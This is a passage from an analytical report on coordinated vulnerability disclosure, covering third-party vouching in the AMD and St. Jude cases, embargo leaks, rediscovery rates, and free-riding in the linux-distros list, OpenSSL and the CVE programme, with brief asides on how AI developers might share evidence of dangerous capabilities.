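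CTS Labs' chief technology officer, Luk-Zilberman, explained the company's approach in a letter, *Response to the amdflaws publication*. Luk-Zilberman complains that ordinary coordinated disclosure lets the vendor decide whether customers hear about a danger before there is a fix, and wanted finders to announce a flaw and its impact at once but publish the technical details only after the vendor had repaired it. Luk-Zilberman admits that this plan has a serious weakness, because people who can't see the details have little reason to believe the finder.

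CTS Labs hired Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, and gave it a technical report, working attack code for each flaw and step-by-step instructions. CTS Labs executives told Cutress (2018), in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, that Trail of Bits ran the attacks without help and reproduced every result in four or five days.

CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits $16,000, according to a Reuters report carried in Computerworld's *Security firm says it has found AMD chip flaws* (2018). Trail of Bits mentioned only its standard consulting rates, and CTS Labs wouldn't discuss money. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, said he had expected to look at one flaw out of curiosity and sent an invoice when 13 arrived. He also said he had no position in AMD's stock and no arrangement to benefit from the research. A consulting fee could still make a reviewer reluctant to disappoint a client, but a share of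 the profits from a collapse in AMD's stock would be a much greater temptation.

Guido publicly confirmed the flaws on the day of the announcement. Tenable, another security company, wrote that the announcement would have been difficult to take seriously without his confirmation. Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) then reported that the attack code worked as described on the hardware the firm tested. The summary deferred to AMD on the full impact, but said most users faced no immediate risk because attackers would need a lot of work to build usable tools even with the full details. Trail of Bits had also advised CTS Labs to report the flaws through a CERT, and Guido told SearchSecurity that nobody had warned him the announcement would come so soon (*Leaked report on AMD chip flaws raises ethical disclosure questions*).

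So the flaws were real, but it was less clear that they mattered as much as CTS Labs claimed, because all of the attacks required administrator access to the machine. Schneier (2018), in *Israeli Security Company Attacks AMD by Publishing Zero-Day Exploits*, called the flaws "kind of meh" and quoted the security researcher Nicholas Weaver, who noted that an attacker with that much control has, for most purposes, already won.

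CTS-Labs replied that AMD's secure processor, a small computer inside the main chip, exists to keep some secrets even from an administrator. An attacker who took it over could hide from antivirus programs, keep control after the operating system was reinstalled, and steal the passwords needed to reach other machines. That is a good reason for a company with valuable secrets to care, but it doesn't justify telling the general public that lives are at risk.

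Check Point, a larger Israeli security company, examined two of the 13 flaws for free at CTS Labs' request. Check Point Research's *Check Point Responds to AMD Flaws* (2018) confirmed both as valid but suggested that the original report might have misrepresented how an attack would work and what it could achieve. Luk-Zilberman regretted not using five validators from the start. Five validators would have made the flaws' existence even harder to deny, but if they had all run the same code on the same machines, they would have provided almost no further evidence of how much the flaws mattered.

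AMD confirmed the flaws on March 20. Its statement, which appears in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018), stressed the need for administrator access and promised patches within weeks, while CTS Labs had predicted many months. AMD's estimate was closer for its own part of the work. It sent computer makers fixes for its server processors and the chipset flaws within about 30 days, according to Overclock3D's *AMD ships CTS Labs vulnerability patches to ecosystem partners*. But on May 3, seven weeks after CTS Labs announced the flaws, *AMD ships patches to address flaws unearthed by CTS Labs* (Tyson, 2018) reported that computer makers were still testing those fixes and AMD had yet to send out the rest.

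The technical details seem to have stayed secret better than the report about them did. CTS Labs gave the full details to AMD, Microsoft, Dell, HP and several security companies. Schneier thought that even the public descriptions would probably let others reproduce the attacks. But *An Arbitrary Read Exploit for Ryzenfall*, Kaplan's published reconstruction of one attack, uses a method that CTS Labs itself had presented at a conference in 2019, by which time AMD had fixed the flaw. Kaplan got stuck at first and needed hints from the researchers who found it.

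The report, by contrast, had reached a short-seller before publication. Viceroy Research, which profits when the share prices of companies it criticizes fall, published 25 pages on the flaws within hours of the announcement. It declared AMD worth "$0.00" and predicted bankruptcy, but AMD's stock closed up 1% that day. Viceroy's founder, Fraser Perring, said an anonymous tipster had emailed the report, but gave different accounts of when. CTS Labs and Guido both denied sending it, and Motherboard found no evidence that CTS Labs had worked with Viceroy. But CTS Labs said in its disclaimer that it might have an economic interest in the share prices of the companies it wrote about.

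### MedSec and St. Jude Medical

Two years earlier, the security company MedSec had openly done what people suspected CTS Labs of doing. It found flaws in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators and took them to the hedge fund Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's stock. MedSec received a fee and a share of any profit from the trade. Motherboard called the partnership "likely a first".

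Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016, without warning St. Jude. The report described one attack that made an implant malfunction and another that drained its battery. Both used the bedside monitor that sends a patient's data to the doctor. The report omitted the details needed to repeat the attacks. Muddy Waters also predicted that St. Jude could lose close to half its revenue for about two years. The stock fell about 5% that day. St. Jude denied the claims and sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation.

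Researchers at the University of Michigan, led by the medical device security expert Kevin Fu, soon questioned part of the report's evidence, a screen of error messages presented as a sign that an attack had crashed a defibrillator. They produced the same messages with a defibrillator that was working normally but not connected to a heart. They said this evidence could not support the report's conclusion, but they did not call the report false.

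In October the security company Bishop Fox reported that the disputed statements by Muddy Waters and MedSec were largely accurate. It had tested the devices itself, and said it could use the bedside monitor to make an implant deliver a shock or stop treating the patient. The defendants' lawyers had hired Bishop Fox for the lawsuit, so a reader had reason to expect a favorable report whatever the truth was. But St. Jude's lawyers could challenge the findings in court, which gave Bishop Fox a good reason not to invent any.

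On January 9, 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that someone could alter the bedside monitor and use it to drain an implant's battery or to deliver inappropriate pacing or shocks. St. Jude released a patch for the monitor the same day. In August the FDA announced an update for the pacemakers themselves, which affected about 465,000 devices in the United States.

Fu's team and Bishop Fox could therefore both be right, because the implants were vulnerable but an error screen was poor evidence of a crash. The prediction of financial disaster was much less accurate. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by such an attack, and advised people to keep using the monitors because the benefits outweighed the risk. Abbott had completed its purchase of St. Jude, for about $25 billion, a few days before the FDA's announcement. No complete instructions for the attacks seem to have become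 public in the four and a half months before the first patch.

### What made the vouching persuasive

An outsider's word might be more convincing if they doubted the claim before seeing the evidence, if the statement goes against their interest, if the details will soon be public, or if the claim is narrow enough to check. The cases met these conditions to different degrees.

| | DNS, 2008 | St. Jude, 2016 | AMD, 2018 |
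|---|---|---|---|
| Known sceptic | Ptacek, who changed his mind within days | None among those who vouched | None; Guido disliked the hype but had not doubted the flaws |
| Statement against interest | Ptacek admitted an error; Vixie's own software needed the patch | None from MedSec's side | Trail of Bits played down the danger its client was advertising |
| Near date for full publication | Yes, about 30 days | No | No |
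| Narrow claim | The flaw is new and serious, so patch now | Bishop Fox endorsed a broad set of statements | The code works on the hardware tested |

A converted sceptic is persuasive mainly because the finder didn't choose someone who already agreed. CTS Labs missed a chance to convert one when it refused to show its evidence to Cutress, who was openly suspicious of the company and had asked to see it under a non-disclosure agreement. The executives said Israeli export law allowed them to share the evidence abroad only with companies that could help fix the flaws, an explanation that a legal contact of Cutress dismissed. Whether or not the law required the refusal, it left CTS Labs with a validator it had paid and a hostile press.

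Ptacek's case also shows the risk of briefing sceptics. The finder has to give the secret to someone who has been arguing about it in public and may have a blog post ready. Ptacek gave Kaminsky a valuable endorsement on about July 9, but the secret got out through Ptacek's company on July 21. CIRG's cryptographers face a similar tradeoff whenever they consider showing a code-breaking result to another expert.

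A reviewer paid by the finder could still vouch convincingly if it also reported facts that went against the finder's interest. The finder paid Trail of Bits, yet AMD's statement of March 20 referred readers to Trail of Bits' post for an explanation of how difficult the attacks would be. Both sides could use the attestation because it confirmed the flaws without endorsing the finder's sales pitch. Bishop Fox was less convincing because its findings supported its client on nearly every point, and readers couldn't tell whether it would have reported anything unfavorable.

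The publication date mattered a great deal in 2008 because, if the DNS flaw had turned out to be old news, everyone at Black Hat would have learned within a month that Vixie, Dagon and Ptacek had been wrong. Neither of the other finders set a date, but both were accusing a vendor that had the product, the expertise and a strong motive to expose a false claim. AMD took a week to check the claim about its products. St. Jude fought the claim about its own, and a regulator took more than four months to check it. An AI developer that withholds a dangerous capability of its own model has no opponent like this unless the capability threatens someone else's product, and even then the opponent would have to see the evidence.

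Narrow claims that a flaw existed were right every time, while sweeping predictions about bankruptcy and lost revenue failed. But these are famous cases, and three correct confirmations are too few to show how reliable vouching is. Even if outsiders were wrong 30% of the time, they would get three cases in a row right about a third of the time.

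## Why do embargoes leak?

Embargoes can leak by accident, as when Matasano published its blog post about the DNS flaw too early. They can also leak when someone who knows the secret passes it on deliberately or acts on it where others can see. A fix may reveal where the flaw was. People may look for a secret because they have heard that it exists, as Halvar Flake did in 2008. Some recipients are also legally required to tell their government.

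### Microsoft's early-warning program

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on one Tuesday a month, and attackers can start studying them immediately. So since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of the flaws in advance, sometimes with code that demonstrates an attack. An antivirus company can then protect customers who haven't installed the patch yet. In return, the company signs a non-disclosure agreement.

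The clearest leak involved a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature, which the Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found in 2011 and sold to the broker ZDI. Microsoft released the patch on March 13, 2012. Two days later, it learned of public code that could crash an unpatched machine. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code's details appeared to match what MAPP partners had received.

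Auriemma recognized a packet of data in the code that he had built, according to PCR's *Microsoft fingers Chinese firm in RDP flaw leak* (2012). This was good evidence of where the code came from, but it didn't identify the leaker, because several parties had received the packet. Some people suspected Auriemma or ZDI, and both denied leaking it, as Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported. On May 3 Microsoft named Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network security company, as the source and expelled it from MAPP, according to *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group* (Burt, 2012). Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak.

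In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email server, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). A worldwide hacking campaign followed, which Microsoft blamed on a Chinese espionage group called Hafnium. The article does not name the partners or report the outcome of any inquiry.

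The other suspected leak concerns SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft told MAPP partners about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, 2025, and first saw attempts to exploit them on July 7. It released a patch the next day. Dustin Childs of ZDI said the "likeliest scenario" was that someone in MAPP had used the information to build the attacks (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*). Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories" and disclosed no findings. Beijing denied any involvement in the hacking.

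The timing suggests a leak, since attackers with no inside knowledge would probably not have happened to start in the two weeks between the first notice and the patch. But Microsoft patches dozens of flaws in a typical month, so an attack will occasionally begin just before a patch by chance, and those are the cases where people suspect a leak.

MAPP went through about 200 monthly releases between its launch and the SharePoint attacks. If all three suspected leaks were real, about 1.5% of those releases leaked, not counting any leaks that went unnoticed. That is a fairly good record, but hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies through SharePoint, including the agency that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. If a leak did start those attacks, it may have done more harm than MAPP prevented over many months without leaks.

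In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending demonstration code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These partners now receive only general information, six hours before patches are released. Other partners can get 24 hours' notice, and experienced partners that share their own threat data can get five days. Microsoft still lists Alibaba and Baidu as partners, so it has restricted Chinese companies as a group without expelling them.

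### China's 48-hour rule

The law behind those restrictions took effect on September 1, 2021. It requires a company that learns of a flaw in its product to report it to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) interpret the duty as also covering flaws in products that a company only uses. They cite Alibaba Cloud, which Chinese regulators suspended from a partnership in December 2021 for failing to report a flaw in Log4j, software that Alibaba does not make.

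So a Chinese company that learns of a flaw under embargo may have to choose between breaking the embargo and breaking the law. A non-disclosure agreement is little help, because it can't override a legal duty.

The rule also requires the ministry to share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. It is a reasonable inference that Chinese state hackers then use some of these flaws. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and called this a "likely" result of the rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The rule also can't explain the 2012 leak or the Exchange attacks, which became public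 in March 2021, because China had not yet adopted the rule.

The rule could also keep foreign coordinators out of a case. It bars anyone from giving details of a flaw to an overseas organization other than the product's maker, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Read literally, it would let a Chinese researcher report a Windows flaw to Microsoft but not to CERT/CC.

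Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer programs that pay people to report flaws, was more worried that other countries would copy the requirement. Each government would then hold a large collection of unpatched flaws, which its adversaries could steal. If an embargo included companies from ten such countries, ten governments would also learn of the flaw, whether or not the coordinator had chosen to tell them.

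### OpenBSD's early patch

A recipient that tells nobody can still give a secret away by releasing a fix to protect its own users. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a weakness in WPA2, the standard that encrypted most Wi-Fi traffic, and called the attack KRACK. On July 15 he told the developers of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, about the weakness and proposed to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, objected that it was very discouraging to write a fix and then wait a month to release it. As a compromise, Vanhoef allowed the project to release its fix without explaining what it was for.

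Vanhoef then realized how many products had the flaw and brought in CERT/CC, which sent a broad notice to vendors on August 28. Publication moved to October 16. OpenBSD released its fix on August 30, so for 47 days anyone who compared its old and new code could have found the flaw while most other systems were still exposed. There is no public evidence that anyone did.

Vanhoef came to regret the compromise and said that OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo. On a BSD users' mailing list, Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, offered a fair defense of OpenBSD, pointing out that August 30 matched the deadline it had first received. OpenBSD's Wi-Fi developer also thought the public had waited far too long for such a simple patch. The embargo had been extended because it now included many more vendors, and the slowest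 needed more time. A vendor that was ready in July had to leave its own users exposed while it waited for the slower ones.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Google's researchers reported the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown to Intel in June 2017. Attackers could use the flaws to read passwords, encryption keys and other data in protected memory. The companies involved planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, but the news came out on January 3.

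By then the secret had been getting out for weeks. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told a Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC that public information had started to appear in November. This was partly because Linux developers write their code in public. They were hurriedly changing how the system separates its own memory from that of other programs, which would slow many computers down. They said the change protected against a much less serious attack, but that didn't seem to justify the slowdown. Outsiders concluded that there was probably a serious processor flaw, and some began trying to identify it.

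In this case the developers had little choice, because they couldn't test such a large change without showing it to many people. The more disruptive a repair is, the harder it is to explain away. A bank would attract attention in the same way if it suddenly replaced one encryption method across all its systems after a confidential briefing about an AI developer's code-breaking result.

Intel told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, about the CPU bugs before it told the US government, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). Parts of the Chinese government may therefore have known before the US government did, but nobody has shown this. Intel said it had planned to brief the US government before January 9 but couldn't because the news came out early (Digital Trends). Of the 12 companies that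 senators questioned, only IBM said it had contacted the government before January 3 (MeriTalk). None had asked CERT/CC for help.

There was a reasonable argument for telling Alibaba, because it runs large data centers where many customers share the same processors. But the vendors told some private companies before the officials responsible for protecting hospitals and power stations found out. If the same thing happened today, China's reporting rule would probably require the Chinese companies they told to inform their government within two days.

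### How the risk grows

Suppose each recipient has a probability *p* of leaking in any given week, independently of the others. The chance that one recipient keeps the secret for a week is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* recipients keep it for *t* weeks is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). The table shows the chance of at least one leak when *p* is 0.5%.

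| Recipients | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 22% | 48% |
| 20 | 33% | 63% | 93% |

Only the product of *n* and *t* matters, so halving the number of recipients reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the time.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and it is far too high for ordinary flaws. Manion knew of only "a few leaks" by organizations that CERT/CC had notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. If that means five leaks in 20,000 cases, each with five recipients and a six-week embargo, the weekly probability that a given recipient leaks would be about 0.0008%, or one six-hundredth of the assumed figure. At that rate, a ten-week embargo with 20 recipients would have a 0.2% chance of leaking.

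But most of those cases involved flaws that few people would try hard to steal, and a recipient that quietly sold one to an attacker might never have been caught. Manion also thought that a secret as big as Spectre and Meltdown was unlikely to survive a long embargo. The chance of a leak must depend heavily on what the secret is worth, so CERT/CC's good record with router flaws is weak evidence about how long a method for breaking widely used encryption would stay secret.

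The assumption of independence also fails in several ways. If 20 recipients all read the secret on one shared platform and the only danger is that someone hacks it, there is one chance of a leak each week instead of 20. At 0.5% a week, the risk over ten weeks is 5%, compared with 63% in the table, but a hack would expose all 20 copies at once.

Uncertainty about *p* matters too. Suppose half of all secrets are worthless to thieves and never leak, while the rest leak with a weekly probability of 1% per recipient. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance of a leak with 20 recipients over ten weeks is now 43% overall and 87% for the valuable secrets, whose risk a coordinator most needs to know.

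The formula can also underestimate the risk of a leak. Recipients tell colleagues and suppliers, so *n* grows during the embargo, often without the coordinator's knowledge. The weekly risk may also rise as hints accumulate and more people start testing the fix.

If an intermediary promises to keep an AI developer's evidence secret forever, the chance that it will eventually leak keeps growing. Even if each of five reviewers had only a 0.01% chance of leaking it per week, the chance of a leak within five years would be about 12%. The intermediary could reduce this risk by destroying its copies after checking the evidence, although the reviewers would still remember the main idea.

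### Rediscovery

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often rediscovery happens, and their estimates are far apart.

The RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 software flaws that a private group had found and kept for its own attack programs. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of them. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that 15% to 20% of the flaws were discovered at least twice within a year. For Android alone, 20% were rediscovered within 90 days.

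The studies measured different things. The private group had reason to keep flaws that it expected others to miss, and the RAND study counted a rediscovery only when it became public. A spy agency's secret rediscovery would not appear in the data, so 5.7% is probably too low. The records in *Taking Stock* come from popular products that many people were searching at once, often with similar tools. Two reports of the same flaw may not be fully independent if both finders followed the same hint. The *Taking Stock* estimate is more relevant to a flaw in code that many people are examining, and RAND's to an obscure flaw.

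The choice of estimate matters a great deal for a 90-day embargo. The risk is below 2% by RAND's annual rate, which a coordinator could reasonably ignore, but one in five by the Android figure. Both estimates are worrying over longer periods. If the annual rates stayed constant, others would find about a quarter of withheld flaws within five years by RAND's estimate, and between 56% and 67% by the other estimate.

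Both studies also predate large-scale AI searches for flaws. When many people run similar models on the same code, they tend to find the same bugs, as curl's maintainers have noticed and as the rapid rediscovery of Dirty Frag suggests. The 2017 rates are therefore better treated as minimums. Neither study covered advances in code-breaking or dangerous AI capabilities. The rediscovery rate for those probably depends on how many other developers have a comparable model and how soon they think to ask it the same question.

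### What the countermeasures cost

Telling fewer people reduces the risk of a leak, but those left out can't prepare. After the early news about Spectre and Meltdown, many organizations put considerable effort into understanding flaws that posed little immediate danger to them, and Manion argued that this distracted them from more urgent problems. He thought the vendors had put too much weight on preventing early disclosure. His organization, CERT/CC, usually notifies more parties than the vendors did and accepts a higher risk of a leak.

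CERT/CC recommends shorter embargoes for cases with many vendors, because the chance of failure "grows dramatically" as more of them join. Shorter embargoes leave less time for testing. Manion partly blamed a lack of lead time for the faulty updates that followed Meltdown. Microsoft's first fix for Windows 7 allowed any user to read the system's protected memory and take complete control of the computer, and another Windows update left some machines with AMD processors unable to start.

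A coordinator can also release details in stages, so that those who must write the fix learn everything early and others learn less, or learn it later. CERT/CC did this when it surveyed DNS vendors before explaining the flaw. But a late notice may be nearly useless. A security company that gets a general description six hours before a patch can call in extra staff, but it probably can't build and test a defense, so its customers are less safe than those of a company with five days' notice. Microsoft has a program that warns selected governments five days before a flaw is due to become public. Spectre and Meltdown became public six days early, so a warning on that schedule would have arrived too late.

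A coordinator could help identify a leaker by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, for instance with a different unused number in the demonstration code. Auriemma's packet worked somewhat like such a mark, but every recipient apparently had the same one, so it could only show that the leaked code was derived from Auriemma's. Microsoft says it takes some confidential steps to prevent misuse of MAPP but has not said whether they include marking copies.

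Preparing and tracking a separately marked copy for each recipient takes work, and a careless change could break the code. A mark also disappears if the leaker rewrites the code, and two recipients can find it by comparing their copies. Marking works worst for a secret that can be explained in a sentence, such as which mathematical problem has a weakness. A mark identifies the leaker only after a copy turns up, so it doesn't help against a recipient who uses the secret quietly.

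Legal agreements and the threat of expulsion give recipients a reason to be careful. A company whose products rely on early warnings from MAPP could lose customers if it lost access. But CERT/CC notes that getting everyone in a large case to sign a binding agreement often isn't feasible. It also advises against punishing suspected leakers, though it accepts that others may decline to work with them in future. Caution about punishment is sensible when the only evidence is timing, as with SharePoint, because an independent discovery can look just like a leak. Expelling an innocent company would leave its customers without early protection and wouldn't stop the real source.

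## Who does the work of coordination, and who benefits without doing it?

Someone has to read the reports of flaws, follow up with the vendors and remind everyone of the publication date. Most people who benefit do none of this work, and those who could help but leave it to others are free-riding.

Economists explain free-riding in terms of a *public good*, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep from people who didn't pay for it. A published warning about a flaw is a public good. So is a published attestation about an AI model, since a bank that paid nothing for the check can read the result as easily as one that did.

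Suppose companies A and B rely on the same free software library. Either can spend $60,000 a year on finding the library's flaws and coordinating the fixes, and every $60,000 spent saves each company $40,000 in losses. The table shows the net result for each company.

| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A +$20,000, B +$20,000 | A −$20,000, B +$40,000 |
| A doesn't pay | A +$40,000, B −$20,000 | A $0, B $0 |

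Company A is $20,000 better off not paying, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. So neither pays, although both would gain if both did. Adding more companies that benefit doesn't solve the problem. With 100 such companies, the first $60,000 spent would prevent $4 million in losses, but only $40,000 of that would go to the company that spent it, so no company would gain by spending it alone.

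A party that benefits enough may pay for coordination even if nobody else contributes. If the work cost $60,000 and saved A $100,000 and B $40,000, A could pay for all of it and still come out $40,000 ahead, while B would get its savings for free. This is probably part of why Google funds Project Zero, and why free-riding usually leaves too little coordination rather than none.

When an early warning is embargoed rather than published, the coordinator chooses who receives it and can drop a recipient that gives nothing in return. But it can't stop outsiders who never hear about the flaw from benefiting when they install the patch. A hospital may be safer because of a mailing list it has never heard of, and the coordinator could deny it that benefit only by withholding the patch from everyone.

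### The linux-distros list

Many organizations package Linux and other free software into operating systems called distributions. Distributions share most of their components, so one flaw can affect all of them. Their security staff hear about such flaws early on linux-distros, a private mailing list run by Openwall, a security project whose founder uses the name Solar Designer. A companion list includes the same staff plus those of FreeBSD and a few other systems.

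Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives nine conditions for joining. An applicant must maintain a Unix-like system that people outside its own organization use. It needs at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public, because a distributor that takes months would gain little from a few days' warning. Distributors that only rebuild someone else's system normally don't qualify. Someone already on the list, or active in the public security community for years, must vouch for the applicant.

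An embargo on the list can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. During the embargo, members may use the information only to repair their systems for their users and, in rare extreme cases, to protect the servers those users depend on most. When it ends, the person who reported the flaw must post enough detail on a public list, oss-security, for non-members to fix it too.

Members also have to help run the list, but that condition came late. In *Request for linux-distros vs openwall org membership* (2012), Kurt Seifried, who worked at Red Hat, told a representative of the Linux company MontaVista, "I honestly forgot you guys were on the list". He couldn't remember ever seeing a message from them.

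In *accepting new members to (linux-)distros lists*, Solar Designer (2017) listed 18 tasks and asked members to take responsibility for particular ones. The technical tasks included testing patches and checking whether similar software had the same flaw. The administrative tasks included objecting to publication dates that were too late and watching for leaks. These jobs had been "everyone's and thus no one's responsibility", and they often fell to Solar Designer. Assigning tasks would also show whether a member was still paying attention, because a member that neglected its task would have to explain why.

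Two days later nobody had volunteered. Solar Designer argued that the lists had to be either run better, to make up for the harm embargoes can do, or shut down. When the member company Wind River offered to help but said it couldn't manage the administrative tasks alone, Solar Designer estimated that all of them together took about an hour a day, which is three minutes each if split among 20 members.

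Solar Designer reported that by July 14, 16 days after the first request, nobody was responsible for any of the six technical tasks or for five of the 13 administrative ones. Twelve members had no task, including Amazon, Oracle and Google's Chrome OS. Gentoo, a distribution run by volunteers, was already sending reminders and collecting statistics. Members may have been doing some of the unassigned work informally, but the richest ones were clearly slow to commit to tasks.

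Members later carried out their duties better. *Contributing Back* (Solar Designer, 2020) publicly thanks staff at Ubuntu, Amazon and VMware for handling their tasks well. But Gentoo had stopped contributing in October 2019. According to *Gentoo's "contributing back" linux-distros tasks* (Solar Designer, 2020), other members covered its reminders, but nobody took over the statistics for a year, even though Amazon was the named backup.

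By May 2025, 18 of the 19 technical and administrative tasks had a named holder. Red Hat had four, Ubuntu had three, and Openwall had taken on the statistics itself. Openwall's *Recent Changes* records that Chrome OS came off the list that July, which left 20 Linux distributors, six of them with no named task. Those six may still help when a flaw concerns them, so it would be unfair to call them all free-riders. Nor does being named for a task prove that a distributor is doing it.

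The time limit mostly holds. Openwall logged 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median of 6.7 days between the private report and the public posting, and 130 were posted within 15 days. The longest delay, nearly 58 days, was for a report whose sender had asked for a 90-day embargo and which was dismissed as "AI slop" in the eventual posting.

The workload has grown too. Openwall logged 79 reports in 2025, and the monthly rate has since roughly doubled. One report can also cover many flaws, and in October 2026 curl announced 24 in a single message. The old estimate of an hour a day is probably too low now.

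In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (Solar Designer, 2023), Johannes Segitz of SUSE, a former subscriber, complains that the list's 14-day time limit leads people to share information among themselves first and tell the list late. A small distributor without the right contacts then gets less warning than the rules suggest.

Openwall could expel members that contribute nothing, but this would mostly hurt their users. Suppose 20 serious flaws a year affect a distributor's system, and without early warning the distributor takes three days longer to release each fix. Its users would be exposed for up to 60 more days a year, although they had no say in whether it contributed. Expulsion is hardest to carry out against a distributor with millions of users, which is also likely to have the most staff to spare.

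### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Free-riding can also leave the software itself with too few people to check it. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years and left about half a million websites vulnerable.

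Some of the world's richest companies used OpenSSL for free, but only one person worked on it full-time. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled its money, wrote that it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from consulting contracts, but never as much as $1 million a year. Those customers paid for features they wanted, which seldom included a careful review of old code.

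Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, though Marquess thought the project needed at least six.

More money might not have prevented Heartbleed, since an OpenSSL developer reviewed the faulty code and missed the mistake. But two extra developers cost very little compared with the emergency work the flaw caused, and the companies could have afforded them at any time before 2014. They paid once they had learned from a disaster what the library was worth to them, and a project whose flaws haven't yet caused a disaster can't count on the same funding.

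### The CVE catalogue and the National Vulnerability Database

CVE numbers let a vendor's patch, a government warning and a company's scanning software all refer to the same flaw. Companies all over the world use the CVE catalogue, but the US government pays for it through CISA. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the program under contract.

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that funding for the CVE program would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). CADE Project's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* reported that the extension lasted 11 months under a contract worth $57.8 million.

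Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem of contract administration. MITRE credited "incremental funding" with keeping the program going, in a statement quoted in Krebs on Security's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025). The difference mattered little to users, because a delayed signature at one agency would have interrupted the service just as a lack of money would have.

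The CVE program's funding now looks safer. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated their contract to remove the expiry date, and unnamed sources said the program had become a protected line in CISA's budget. According to minutes that CSO quoted, the program's board heard in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". A new nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, also wants to give the program a longer-term base.

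A law might protect the program better than a budget line. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into the annual defense bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That is a real drawback when AI is changing the number of flaws so quickly. Secure funding doesn't guarantee good work either. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that CISA published a plan in September to improve the catalogue's data, but that experts complained the agency had not released the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement.

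A CVE entry often contains little more than a short description. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds a severity score and a list of affected products in its National Vulnerability Database, but it has fallen far behind. The annual number of new CVEs rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that NIST completed 42,000 entries in 2025 but still fell further behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April 2026 (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*).

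NIST has therefore stopped trying to complete every entry. It now prioritizes the flaws it considers riskiest and labels the rest "Not Scheduled", including the backlog from before March 1, 2026, though users can request a particular entry by email. The remaining flaws still need analysis. If 1,000 companies each spend half an hour working out whether the same unscored flaw affects them, they spend 500 hours on work that one analyst could have done once for all of them.

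### Getting the beneficiaries to pay

Making coordination tasks a duty of membership takes little effort, and on the linux-distros mailing list it eventually got most of the tasks assigned. But these duties don't apply to outsiders, and penalizing a member for ignoring them hurts that member's users.

A compulsory levy would reach more of the beneficiaries. If A and B in the table each had to pay $60,000, both would end up $20,000 better off. But it is hard to work out whom to charge and how much, because anyone can copy free software without registering, and so nobody has a reliable record of who uses OpenSSL or how heavily. There is also no authority that can collect from companies in every country.

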